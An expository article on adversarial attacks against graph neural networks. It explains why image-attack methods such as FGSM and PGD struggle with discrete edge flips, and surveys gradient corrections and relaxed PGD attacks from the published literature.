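# Why adversarial attacks from image classification transfer poorly to graphs, and what graph structure changes about the optimisation

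## What does an image attack optimise, and what is different when the input is a graph?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Most early work on attacking neural networks dealt with images. The attacker alters a photograph so slightly that no viewer notices, and the classifier puts it in the wrong class. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations or accounts joined by friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) computes an output for each node from that node's own features and those of nearby nodes. In each round of message passing, every node combines its neighbours' information, so k rounds let information travel k edges. An attacker who adds a fake friendship or deletes a real citation changes where information travels. In 2018 two research groups showed that a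 few such edits can change a GNN's predictions.

Both groups warned that the algorithms built for images suit graphs badly, and later papers have repeated the warning. The warning is about running an algorithm that finds adversarial images on graphs instead. In this literature, "transferability" usually means something else, which is whether an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. The first model is then called a surrogate model because it stands in for one that the attacker cannot inspect. A method can suit its domain very well even when its examples rarely transfer between models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured transfer between models on 1,000 images. An iterated gradient attack fooled the ResNet-50 network on which they ran it 99.6% of the time, but its images fooled a vision transformer,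 a network of a different design, only 7.5% of the time. A cruder one-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 less often (49.2%) but the transformer more often (11.9%).

### Three ways to attack an image

Suppose a classifier with parameters θ receives an image x whose true label is y. The loss L(θ, x, y) increases as the classifier assigns a lower probability to y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

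Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this list into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the method's success to linearity. If a model multiplies the input by n weights of average size m, the step raises the resulting sum by εmn, so changes too small to see at any one pixel add up over thousands of pixels. With ε = 0.007, the method changed a network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

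Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as a maximisation of L(θ, x + δ, y) over a set S of allowed changes δ. Their S is a small norm ball: all changes that move no pixel value by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α, and after each one the projection Π returns the image to the nearest point inside the ball:

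$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor ones. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, and did this for several images from MNIST and from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The maxima were far apart but had nearly equal loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, while conceding that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Much of the confidence in PGD on images rests on this finding, which came from small changes to pixels and is not guaranteed to hold for other kinds of input.

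Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that gives the image a chosen wrong class t:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here Z(x')ᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, before conversion to probabilities. The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and κ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With p = ∞ it is the largest single change, with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, and with p = 0 it is the number of changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the ordinary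 training loss, which earlier work had mostly recommended. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can instead use the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes and is negative when the prediction is wrong.

### The same problem with edges for pixels

The standard task in graph attacks is node classification: given one large graph and labels for a few of its nodes, predict the labels of the rest. The input has two parts. The adjacency matrix A is a table with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 where they do not, and the matrix X holds one row of features per node. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), Kipf and Welling introduced the model that most attack papers test first, the graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer of it computes

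$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \tilde A = A + I, \quad H^{(0)} = X$$

The matrix H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the nodes' current representations, W⁽ˡ⁾ holds trained weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Adding the identity matrix I gives each node an edge to itself, so that it keeps its own information. The diagonal matrix D̃ holds each node's degree, which is its number of edges, including the self-edge. For a single node v, the layer adds up the representations of v and its neighbours u, each divided by √(d̃ᵤ d̃ᵥ), then applies W⁽ˡ⁾ and σ. This division, called degree normalisation, gives neighbours with many edges less weight.

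It also means that one edit has several effects. If node v has three neighbours, d̃ᵥ is 4. Adding an edge brings in a new message and raises d̃ᵥ to 5, which shrinks the messages from the three old neighbours by about 11% and lowers the weight on the node's own features from 1/4 to 1/5. In a two-layer GCN, the effects reach nodes up to two edges away from either end of the new edge.

An edge flip adds an absent edge or removes a present one. With f_θ for the GNN and Δ for the budget, the largest number of flips the attacker may make, the attack becomes

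$$\max_{A'}\; L\big(f_\theta(A', X), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A' \in \{0,1\}^{N\times N}, \quad \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

where A' stays symmetric if the graph is undirected. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, used a constraint of this form, and let the same budget pay for changes to binary node features. Their objective is close kin to the Carlini-Wagner loss: the log-probability of the best wrong class minus that of the original class. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, capped the number of edge changes too, and allowed new edges only between nodes that were already within a set distance of each other.

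The objective is nearly the same for graphs as for images, but the set of allowed inputs is different. PGD can move an image a little, recompute the gradient and move again, because every point inside the norm ball is a valid image. The allowed graphs are isolated points, and the closest ones to A differ from it by a whole edge. An FGSM step applied directly to A would shift every entry by ε, which would produce a matrix of fractions instead of a graph and would also exceed a budget that counts changed entries. An attacker can still compute a gradient by treating the entries of A as real numbers, as Dai and colleagues did, but it is uncertain how well that gradient predicts the effect of adding or removing a whole edge.

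Four citation networks recur in the experiments. Cora has 2,708 documents in seven classes, Citeseer has 3,327 in six, and PubMed has 19,717 in three. The fourth, ogbn-arxiv, comes from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) and covers computer science preprints in 40 subject areas, with papers up to 2017 for training and papers from 2019 onwards for testing. In the table below, its size comes from *Scale-aware Message Passing For Graph Node Classification* (2024), and the other sizes come from Kipf and Welling.

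| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Pairs of nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 3.7 million |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 5.5 million |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 194 million |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 (directed) | 40 | 14.3 billion |

The last column is the number of possible flips if edges have no direction. Even on Cora, a budget of two flips allows about 6.7 trillion combinations, too many to try them all. The edges are also worth attacking because they can improve predictions. On ogbn-arxiv, *Open Graph Benchmark* reports a test accuracy of 55.5% for a plain neural network that sees only each paper's text features and 71.7% for a GCN that also sees the citations.

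### Who attacks what, and when

An evasion attack changes the input of a model that is already trained. A poisoning attack changes the data from which a model will be trained. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, covered both with one formula, which in the notation used so far is

$$\max_{A'}\; L\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X), y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A_{\text{train}}, X)\big)$$

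If A_train is the clean graph, the attack is evasion and θ* is a constant. If A_train is the altered graph A', the attack is poisoning. Every candidate edit then also changes the parameters that training produces, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem nested inside another.

Graph attacks also differ in whether the test nodes are present during training. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes without their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are introduced only after training. Dai and colleagues give classifying papers in a citation database as an example of the transductive setting, and classifying drug molecules, where each molecule is its own graph, as an example of the inductive setting. Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion is unrealistic in the transductive setting because the model's owner has to train it on the data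 that the attacker has manipulated. Dai and colleagues still attacked a fixed, trained classifier in that setting for node classification. A success rate on Cora or Citeseer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was retrained after the attack.

A targeted attack on a graph tries to change the prediction for one node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over many nodes. In image papers, a targeted attack is one that pushes the input towards a particular wrong class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma et al., 2019) uses the image definition, under which the Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted but most attacks on a single node are not.

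Zügner and colleagues also distinguished the target node from the nodes the attacker controls. A fraudster might hijack a few accounts and use them to change the prediction for another account that he cannot access. The researchers call this an influencer attack, as opposed to a direct attack on the target's edges and features. Evasion attacks on images have no counterpart, because changing a fixed classifier's prediction for one image requires editing that image.

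Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific model or defence under test.

### A complaint in three parts

Graphs differ from images in three ways that make image attacks hard to borrow. First, edges are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot take a small step along a gradient. Second, message passing means that an edit at one node changes the computation at others. Third, test nodes are not independent samples, because they share one graph with each other and with the training nodes, whereas an attacker can treat each test image as a separate problem. Many authors merge the last two points, but their consequences differ, because message passing would complicate an attack on a single node even if the attacker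 cared about no other prediction and nobody ever retrained the model.

Zügner and colleagues argued in 2018 that gradient-based approaches are "not suited" to graphs because graph structure is discrete. They listed the transductive setting, where attacks tend to involve poisoning, as a further difficulty. They treated the relations between nodes mainly as an opportunity for the attacker, who can use them to reach the target indirectly. They thought the net effect on robustness was impossible to foresee, because predictions that draw on many nodes might be steadier, or one manipulated node might mislead many others. To handle discreteness, they proposed Nettack, an algorithm that scores flips on a simplified model.

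In the same year, Dai and colleagues drew the same contrast between continuous images and discrete graphs, and added that the combinatorial structure of graphs makes them much harder to attack than text. Their main method uses reinforcement learning, but they also present a gradient attack for cases where the attacker can inspect the model. That attack is a partial counterexample to the claim, which their paper helped establish, that image attacks transfer poorly to graphs.

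The review by Xu and colleagues restated the argument as a list of differences from image classifiers: non-independence, poisoning and discreteness. They put it more mildly, writing that earlier gradient methods "may be invalid" on a discrete search space. Sun and colleagues likewise wrote that transferring knowledge directly from images and language to graphs is difficult. These arguments, based on the form of the data, give reasons to expect trouble but do not establish how much accuracy an adapted image method would lose against one designed for graphs.

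The most recent version puts less emphasis on discreteness. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) object that attack research, including Nettack, PGD on edges, reinforcement learning and meta-learning, has centred on the model, with the graph "treated as a passive substrate". This is better read as an objection to how the attacks are designed, since most of them do rewrite the graph's edges. The attacker extracts a signal from the model but makes little use of what the graph's shape implies about its weak points. Their own attack is derived partly from node degrees, but it changes node features and leaves every edge in place, so it addresses the neglect of structure without testing whether gradients can choose edges.

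### Images are discrete too

The contrast between continuous images and discrete graphs is less sharp than it sounds, because an ordinary image file stores each pixel intensity as an integer from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner treated intensities as real numbers during optimisation and rounded them at the end. Rounding slightly weakened the attack. Where this mattered, they repaired it with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time, and the search never failed. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the ε of their panda example to match the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, which is about the finest change the file format permits.

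Image attacks can treat pixel values as continuous because the 256 allowed levels are so close together that rounding to the nearest one changes a pixel by at most 0.2% of its range. In a graph, rounding an edge weight to 0 or 1 can change it by half its range.

Image attacks lose the advantage of small steps when the attacker may change only a few pixels but may set those to any value. These sparse attacks are nearly as old as dense ones. Carlini and Wagner noted that the count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so they repeatedly ran their p = 2 attack and froze the pixels that mattered least. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out that finding the smallest set of pixel changes that succeeds is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their attack replaces the count with the smooth sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), which approaches the true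 count as σ shrinks, and follows gradients while setting small entries to zero. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) adapts PGD to sparse perturbations because the ordinary version usually cannot find strong ones efficiently.

A paper from November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, examines why gradients struggle here. Changing a pixel completely is a large move, so the gradient's prediction of the effect carries an error that does not fade away. If g is the gradient of the margin m at a pixel and v is the change to that pixel, then

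$$|\Delta m - \langle g, v\rangle| \le \lambda C/2$$

where C is the number of colour channels and λ bounds how quickly the gradient itself changes. A strongly curved margin can thus make the prediction worthless. Measurements partway through the search bear this out. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection used to compare robustness, the correlation between the predicted and the true effect of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the standard CIFAR-10 model it was slightly negative, at −0.09, and on models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it ran from −0.21 to 0.04. On two models trained to resist sparse attacks, the sparse version of PGD failed on 75–84% of the images, while a random search that ignores gradients failed on 35–61%.

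That paper's remedy is to use the gradient only to choose which pixels to try, and to accept a change only if the true loss improves. In 17 of 18 main settings, this attack beat the standard ensemble of three sparse attacks or came within one percentage point of it.

Gradients also misjudge large, all-or-nothing changes on images, and image researchers have found ways to cope with this. Discreteness alone therefore makes graphs a harder case of a known problem. An attacker has far more possible changes to choose from on a graph. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, while Cora, the graph with the fewest nodes of the four, has 3.7 million node pairs. The relations between nodes have no counterpart in these sparse image attacks, because each attack edits a single image to change a single prediction.

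## Why can a gradient misjudge the effect of flipping an edge?

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current graph, which describes only the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight. Flipping the edge changes that weight from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, and the slope can change a lot along the way.

The most direct graph version of FGSM ignores this. *DeepRobust* (2020), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, describes the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) as FGSM modified to fit binary graph data. FGA computes the gradient of the loss for every entry of the adjacency matrix and greedily picks the flip with the largest gradient. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) writes out the estimate behind that choice:

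$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} \cdot \Delta A_{ij}$$

where ΔAᵢⱼ is +1 if the attacker adds the edge and −1 if he removes it. After each flip the attack computes the gradient again on the altered graph, and it repeats this until the budget is spent. The estimate would be exact if the loss were a straight line in Aᵢⱼ.

### Curvature and interaction

Number all the possible flips, and let xₚ be the fraction of flip p that the attacker has carried out, from 0 (the clean graph) to 1 (a complete flip). If the attacker makes a set S of flips, the second-order expansion of the loss around the clean graph is

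$$L(S) - L(\varnothing) \approx \sum_{p \in S} g_p + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{p \in S} H_{pp} + \sum_{\substack{p<q \\ p,q \in S}} H_{pq}$$

Here gₚ is the slope of the loss in xₚ, and H holds the second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change. A gradient attack uses only the first sum. The second sum is the curvature along single edges, because the slope for flip p changes as the attacker makes that flip. The third sum is the interaction between edges, because making flip p also changes the slope for flip q.

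On an image, the attacker can shrink both errors relative to the first-order term by taking smaller steps. Halving ε halves the first-order term but cuts the second-order terms to a quarter. The attacker can't do this on a graph, where every step has length 1. The number of interaction terms also grows quickly with the budget, from one pair for two flips to 45 for ten. Changing 5% of Cora's edges means 271 flips and 36,585 pairs, although many of those pairs are too far apart in the graph to affect each other.

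Some of this curvature comes from the graph itself and would remain in a model with no nonlinear functions. For Nettack, Zügner and colleagues removed the nonlinear function from a two-layer GCN, which leaves class scores of the form Â²XW, where Â is the adjacency matrix after degree normalisation. These scores are linear in X, so the gradient for node features is exact as long as the strongest wrong class stays the same. The gradient for edges is not exact, because adding an edge changes the degrees that the model divides by, which produces curvature, and because Â appears twice, which produces interactions between edges. Suppose the target t has no edge to node m, and m has no edge to node v. Adding only m–v does not affect t, so the gradient for that edge is zero, but if the attacker also adds t–m, the features of v reach t through m.

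### A target with hostile neighbours

A small example shows how far curvature can throw off a prediction. A target node and its two neighbours each carry a signal of +1, and the model averages the three. Treat the average as the margin. The attacker attaches k new neighbours that carry −1. The margin is then

$$m(k) = \frac{3-k}{3+k}$$

If a single new edge has weight w, the slope of the margin is −6/(3+w)², which is −2/3 at the clean graph.

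| Hostile edges | True margin | Margin predicted from the clean graph | Slope for the next edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −1/7 | −1.67 | −0.12 |

The attacker needs four edges, but the clean gradient predicts success after two. Two edges leave the margin at 0.2, and three produce a tie. For four edges, the gradient predicts a margin of −1.67, which is impossible because an average of +1s and −1s can't fall below −1. The gradient overestimates the effect of later edges because each new neighbour enlarges the group over which the model averages, so each further hostile neighbour lowers the average by less.

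In this example, the gradient predicts that flipping two edges will lower the margin by 1.33. Each flip alone lowers it by 0.5 instead of the predicted 0.67, so curvature accounts for 0.33 of the error across the two edges. Both flips together lower it by 0.8, although their separate effects add up to 1.0, so interaction accounts for the other 0.2. Including the second derivatives does not fully correct the estimate. The expansion above gives a margin of 0.56 after both flips, which is 0.36 too high, whereas the gradient's prediction was 0.53 too low. The expansion helps identify the two errors, but a flip is too large a step for it to be accurate.

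A gradient with the wrong magnitude is still useful to an attacker if it ranks the best flip first. Recomputing the slope after every flip also helps. In the last column, the slope after one hostile edge is −0.38, and the next edge actually lowers the margin by 0.3. But the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the target has two hostile neighbours and a margin of 0.2. Adding a third hostile neighbour or deleting a friendly one would each bring the margin to 0, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.24 for the addition and 0.16 for the deletion. In this model, gradients overestimate the effect of additions, which enlarge the group, and underestimate the effect of deletions, which shrink it.

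### Two flips that work only together

Interaction can also reverse the sign of an effect. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for two flips, and suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.4\,(x_1 + x_2)$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. L is 0 with neither flip. Either flip alone lowers it to −0.4, which is bad for the attacker, but both together raise it to 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. The gradient at the clean graph is −0.4 for each flip, so the gradient estimate for the pair is −0.8.

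In this example, the loss falls in a straight line as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 with x₂ at 0, and likewise for x₂, so the gradient predicts the effect of each single flip exactly. An attacker who measured the true loss after every single flip would still reject both. The gradient's error in predicting the effect of both flips together comes entirely from their interaction, which is L(both) − L(first) − L(second) + L(neither) = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 1. The second derivatives at the clean graph would not reveal this interaction, because ReLU is flat there and bends only further away.

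Recomputing the gradient after the first flip does not help either. A greedy attacker would not make that flip, and even if they did, the input to ReLU would then be exactly 0. Software normally takes the slope of ReLU there to be 0, so the gradient for the second flip would still be −0.4, although that flip raises the loss by 0.6.

### How often gradients go wrong in trained models

Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient for entries of the adjacency matrix against the actual change in loss from changing them. The gradient was often a poor approximation, and in two of the plots even the signs disagreed. These plots are only examples, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

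*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) looked for both failures in a two-layer GCN on CoraML, a variant of the Cora citation network. For a given node, the experiment drew the other ends of candidate edges at random, so the two edges in each pair shared that node and were likely to interact. Around every node examined, several flips moved the loss in the opposite direction to the one the gradient predicted, and several pairs of flips had one effect separately and the reverse effect together. Both failures appeared with cross-entropy and with the tanh-margin, a loss that squashes the margin into a fixed range. The failures are therefore not confined to a few odd nodes, but the experiment gives no overall rate. Each node has thousands of possible edges, so "several" could still be a small share.

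There is also evidence that first-order estimates can be accurate. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of an edge edit on a model that is then tuned further on the edited graph. The estimate adds the edit's effect on the messages, calculated with the ordinary gradient, to the effect of the change in the model's parameters. On Cora with a four-layer GCN, predicted and actual effects of single edits had correlations of up to 0.95. For 100 edges inserted at once, the correlation for the validation loss was 0.84.

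These figures are far higher than the 0.10 to 0.28 that the November 2026 study of sparse image attacks found for whole-pixel changes on CIFAR-10. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because Heo and colleagues predicted quantities that combine many nodes, where errors can cancel, whereas the image study predicted the margin of a single image. Their formula for the parameter change also uses the loss on the fully edited graph, so that part of the estimate accounts for the whole edit. Still, the result suggests that gradients on edges are useful in at least some cases. Accuracy fell as the number of simultaneous edits rose, which Heo and colleagues attribute to errors in the first-order approximation when the parameters change a lot.

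### What the errors cost an attacker

Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with an FGSM attack adjusted to keep the graph binary. Nettack avoids the gradient for edges by calculating each flip's exact effect on the simplified model. Each attack could make as many changes as the target's degree plus two, and the researchers retrained a GCN afterwards. On their version of Cora, 3% of targets were still correctly classified after FGSM and 1% after Nettack. On Citeseer the figures were 7% and 2%. The gap was much larger on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 edges, where the figures were 41% and 6%. FGSM did worse on PolBlogs than linking the target to random nodes of other classes, which left 36% correctly classified.

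The difference on the citation networks is small partly because both attacks already fooled nearly all the targets. A budget of one edge is a better test of curvature, since a single flip can't interact with other flips. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in its comparison of seven attacks. With one flip against a trained GCN, FGA fooled 27.9% of the targets on Cora and Nettack fooled 29.6%. On Citeseer, FGA fooled 25.5% and Nettack 28.1%, but on PubMed FGA fooled more, with 35.6% against 33.7%.

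Averaged over all budgets and the undefended models, Nettack ranked first on these three graphs with 1.64, and FGA came second with 3.10. The order reversed on two heterophilic graphs, where most edges join nodes of different classes. There FGA was the best of the seven attacks with an average rank of 1.92, and Nettack was second worst with 5.48. On one of them, Squirrel, a single flip chosen by FGA fooled the GCN on 62.4% of targets, against 1.9% for Nettack. Nettack's scores are exact only for the simplified linear model on which it computes them, and that model may be a poor stand-in for the target model on such graphs. Nettack's restrictions on which edges it may change could also play a part. Either way, replacing the gradient with exact scores on a cruder model can make the attack weaker overall.

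### Averaging the slope along the way

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, kept the gradient and tried to correct it. They began with two image attacks, FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which uses the gradients of the model's class scores instead of the gradient of the loss. To push an image towards a chosen class, JSMA gradually changes pixels that raise that class's score while lowering the sum of the others, until the label flips. If any wrong class will do, it lowers the score of the predicted class.

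Wu and colleagues gave two reasons why both attacks go wrong on binary inputs. First, the gradient may point towards raising an entry that is already 1, which is impossible. Second, if the entry is 0, the model may not behave linearly between 0 and 1, so the gradient at 0 may not predict the effect of the flip. For example, if a network computes only ReLU(x), changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at x = 0 is 0. An attacker can easily fix the first problem by discarding impossible flips. Fixing the second requires information about how the model behaves between 0 and 1.

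They took that information from integrated gradients, a method that other researchers had developed to explain the decisions of image classifiers. It compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the slope along the straight line between them:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Along a path from 0 to 1 in the ReLU network, the slope is 1 everywhere except at the starting point, so the average slope is 1, which matches the true change.

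On a graph, the procedure has four steps:

1. To score removals, start from an adjacency matrix of all zeros and move towards the real one in m equal steps. Compute the gradient at each step, and average the results for every edge that exists.
2. To score additions, do the same from a matrix of all ones, and average the results for every edge that does not exist.
3. Rank the possible flips by these averages.
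4. Make the flips in that order until the budget is spent, skipping any that break a rule about what counts as unnoticeable.

The same procedure can be applied to node features. The attack is called IG-FGSM if F is the loss and IG-JSMA if F is the model's class score. For nodes with small margins, Wu and colleagues increased the number of steps, m, until the results were stable.

They checked the scores on one target node by brute force, removing each edge in turn and recording the change in the predicted probability. Most edges did not matter, but the plain gradient gave nearly all of them some importance. Integrated gradients with 20 steps were consistent with the brute-force result.

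IG-JSMA had only a slightly higher success rate than plain JSMA. On 100 random nodes per dataset, with the model retrained after the attack, plain JSMA fooled the GCN on 96% of the nodes in CORA-ML, 94% in Citeseer and 96% in PolBlogs, while IG-JSMA reached 100%, 99% and 99%. In the Nettack experiments, FGSM reached 59% on PolBlogs, much lower than plain JSMA. The two teams chose their targets differently and took gradients of different functions, and such choices seem to have mattered more on PolBlogs than the averaging did.

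A second test, on 40 nodes per dataset, included FGSM and Nettack:

| Attack | CORA-ML: nodes fooled | CORA-ML: mean margin | Citeseer: nodes fooled | Citeseer: mean margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 97.5% | −0.833 | 97.5% | −0.777 |
| JSMA | 100% | −0.828 | 95% | −0.806 |
| Nettack | 97.5% | −0.839 | 97.5% | −0.787 |
| IG-JSMA | 100% | −0.897 | 97.5% | −0.876 |

One node is 2.5% of the sample, so the success rates differ by at most two nodes. The margins are more informative. IG-JSMA made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and on CORA-ML its results varied less from node to node than those of the other attacks.

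A more recent comparison by Mafi and colleagues was less favourable to integrated gradients. Each attack could flip five binary features per target. The integrated-gradient attack succeeded on 13.0% of targets on Cora and 6.0% on CiteSeer, while Nettack succeeded on 19.5% and 10.5%. It also took 154 seconds per target on Cora, against 0.35 seconds for Nettack. Mafi and colleagues used only three integration steps, which may be too few, and they tested features, for which Nettack's simplified model makes gradients exact. The result is therefore little evidence about edges, but it casts doubt on the efficiency that Wu and colleagues claimed for their method.

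### One edge at a time, and what remains

The path that Wu and colleagues describe changes all the edges together. In the example of the hostile neighbours, suppose there are three candidate edges. Along the path from all ones, the average slope for each is −1/3. The three scores add up to −1, which is exactly the effect of adding all three edges, but adding the first edge alone lowers the margin by 0.5. In the ReLU example with two flips, the joint path gives each flip a score of +0.1. That is correct as a share of the pair's +0.2, but an attacker limited to one flip would expect a gain and get −0.4. Integrated gradients therefore account for an edge's interactions, but with every other possible edge at once. On Cora, the all-ones matrix links the target to 2,707 other nodes, while the attacker may be adding only three edges.

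Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, instead moved one edge at a time and left the rest of the graph alone. They objected that integrating over every pair of nodes costs too much, so they used the plain gradient to pick 64 candidates and then averaged the slope at five points between 0 and 1 for each:

$$g_{uv} \approx \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{uv}}\bigg|_{A_{uv} = s/5}$$

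For the first hostile neighbour in the example, this average is −0.47, which is much closer to the true −0.5 than −0.67 is. But the plain gradient still determines which 64 flips are candidates, so a flip with a slope near zero on the clean graph will probably never be one, even if its effect is large later on.

Liu and colleagues tested the correction in an attack that changed 5% of the edges before training. Without the averaging and candidate selection, a GCN's accuracy after the attack was 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points higher on four datasets. On GraphSAGE, another common GNN, the difference ranged from −0.2 to 2.0 points. A separate correction for random variation helped about as much. When the researchers retrained the attacker's own model 500 times from different starting weights, the gradients of two edges varied so much that the less damaging edge could sometimes rank higher. Curvature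 is therefore only one reason a gradient ranks edges badly, and its effect in these experiments was fairly modest.

Averaging the gradient along one edge cannot detect interactions between flips. In the example with two flips, it returns −0.4 for each, which is correct for either flip alone but misleading about their combined effect. Liu and colleagues had the same problem because they moved 16 candidates at a time to save computation. They accepted the resulting error, reasoning that two candidates rarely share a node. That is reasonable when scoring a scattered batch of edges, but when an attacker concentrates flips on one target, the flips usually share a node.

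Recomputing the gradient after each flip accounts for interactions with earlier flips but not later ones. Even on Cora, there are too many pairs of flips to check them all. Results for single targets on CoraML are consistent with this. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with PR-BCD, a gradient attack that works on a random subset of the possible edges at a time. PR-BCD did better with a budget of one edge, and the evolutionary search did better with two or more.

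## Can projected gradient descent be made to work on edges?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can work on edges if the attacker allows fractions of an edge during the search. PGD takes small steps, so the attacker lets each edge flip take any value between 0 and 1, runs PGD on those values as if they were pixels, and converts the result back to whole edges at the end. Xu, Chen and colleagues built an attack this way in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019). They were responding to the view, which they attributed to Dai and colleagues among others, that continuous optimisation does not directly apply to edges. Their attack is the best early evidence that image methods transfer to graphs, because it keeps the loss, the gradient step and the projection, and changes only the set of allowed inputs and the way the search ends.

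### Fractions of a flip

The attack gives every pair of nodes a value s, from 0 (leave the pair alone) to 1 (flip it). If the pair has no edge, s is the weight of a new one. If the pair has an edge, its weight falls to 1 − s. A GCN can process such a graph without modification, because it only multiplies messages by edge weights and adds up the weights to get each node's degree. With n = N(N−1)/2 pairs of nodes and a budget of Δ flips, the allowed set is

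$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{ s \in [0,1]^n : \sum_p s_p \le \Delta \Big\}$$

This set has no gaps, so the attacker can take small steps again. The attack has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to all n values at the current fractional graph.
2. Move along it, to a = s + η∇L(s).
3. Project a back onto the allowed set.
4. Repeat 200 times, with a step size η that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the steps.
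5. Treat each final value as the probability of making that flip. Draw 20 graphs at random, discard those that exceed the budget, and keep the most damaging of the rest.

Xu and colleagues tried both cross-entropy and a margin loss modelled on the Carlini-Wagner attack. They changed one detail of the image version, using the gradient's size as well as its sign. With signs alone, every flip with a positive gradient would have the same value after the first step from the clean graph, so the attack could not distinguish a very damaging flip from a barely useful one.

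### Projecting onto a budget

The projection subtracts the same amount μ from every value and then clips the results to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\Pi(a)_p = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, a_p - \mu)\big)$$

If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, μ is 0. Otherwise μ is the number that makes the total exactly Δ. Xu and colleagues proved that this gives the allowed point closest to a.

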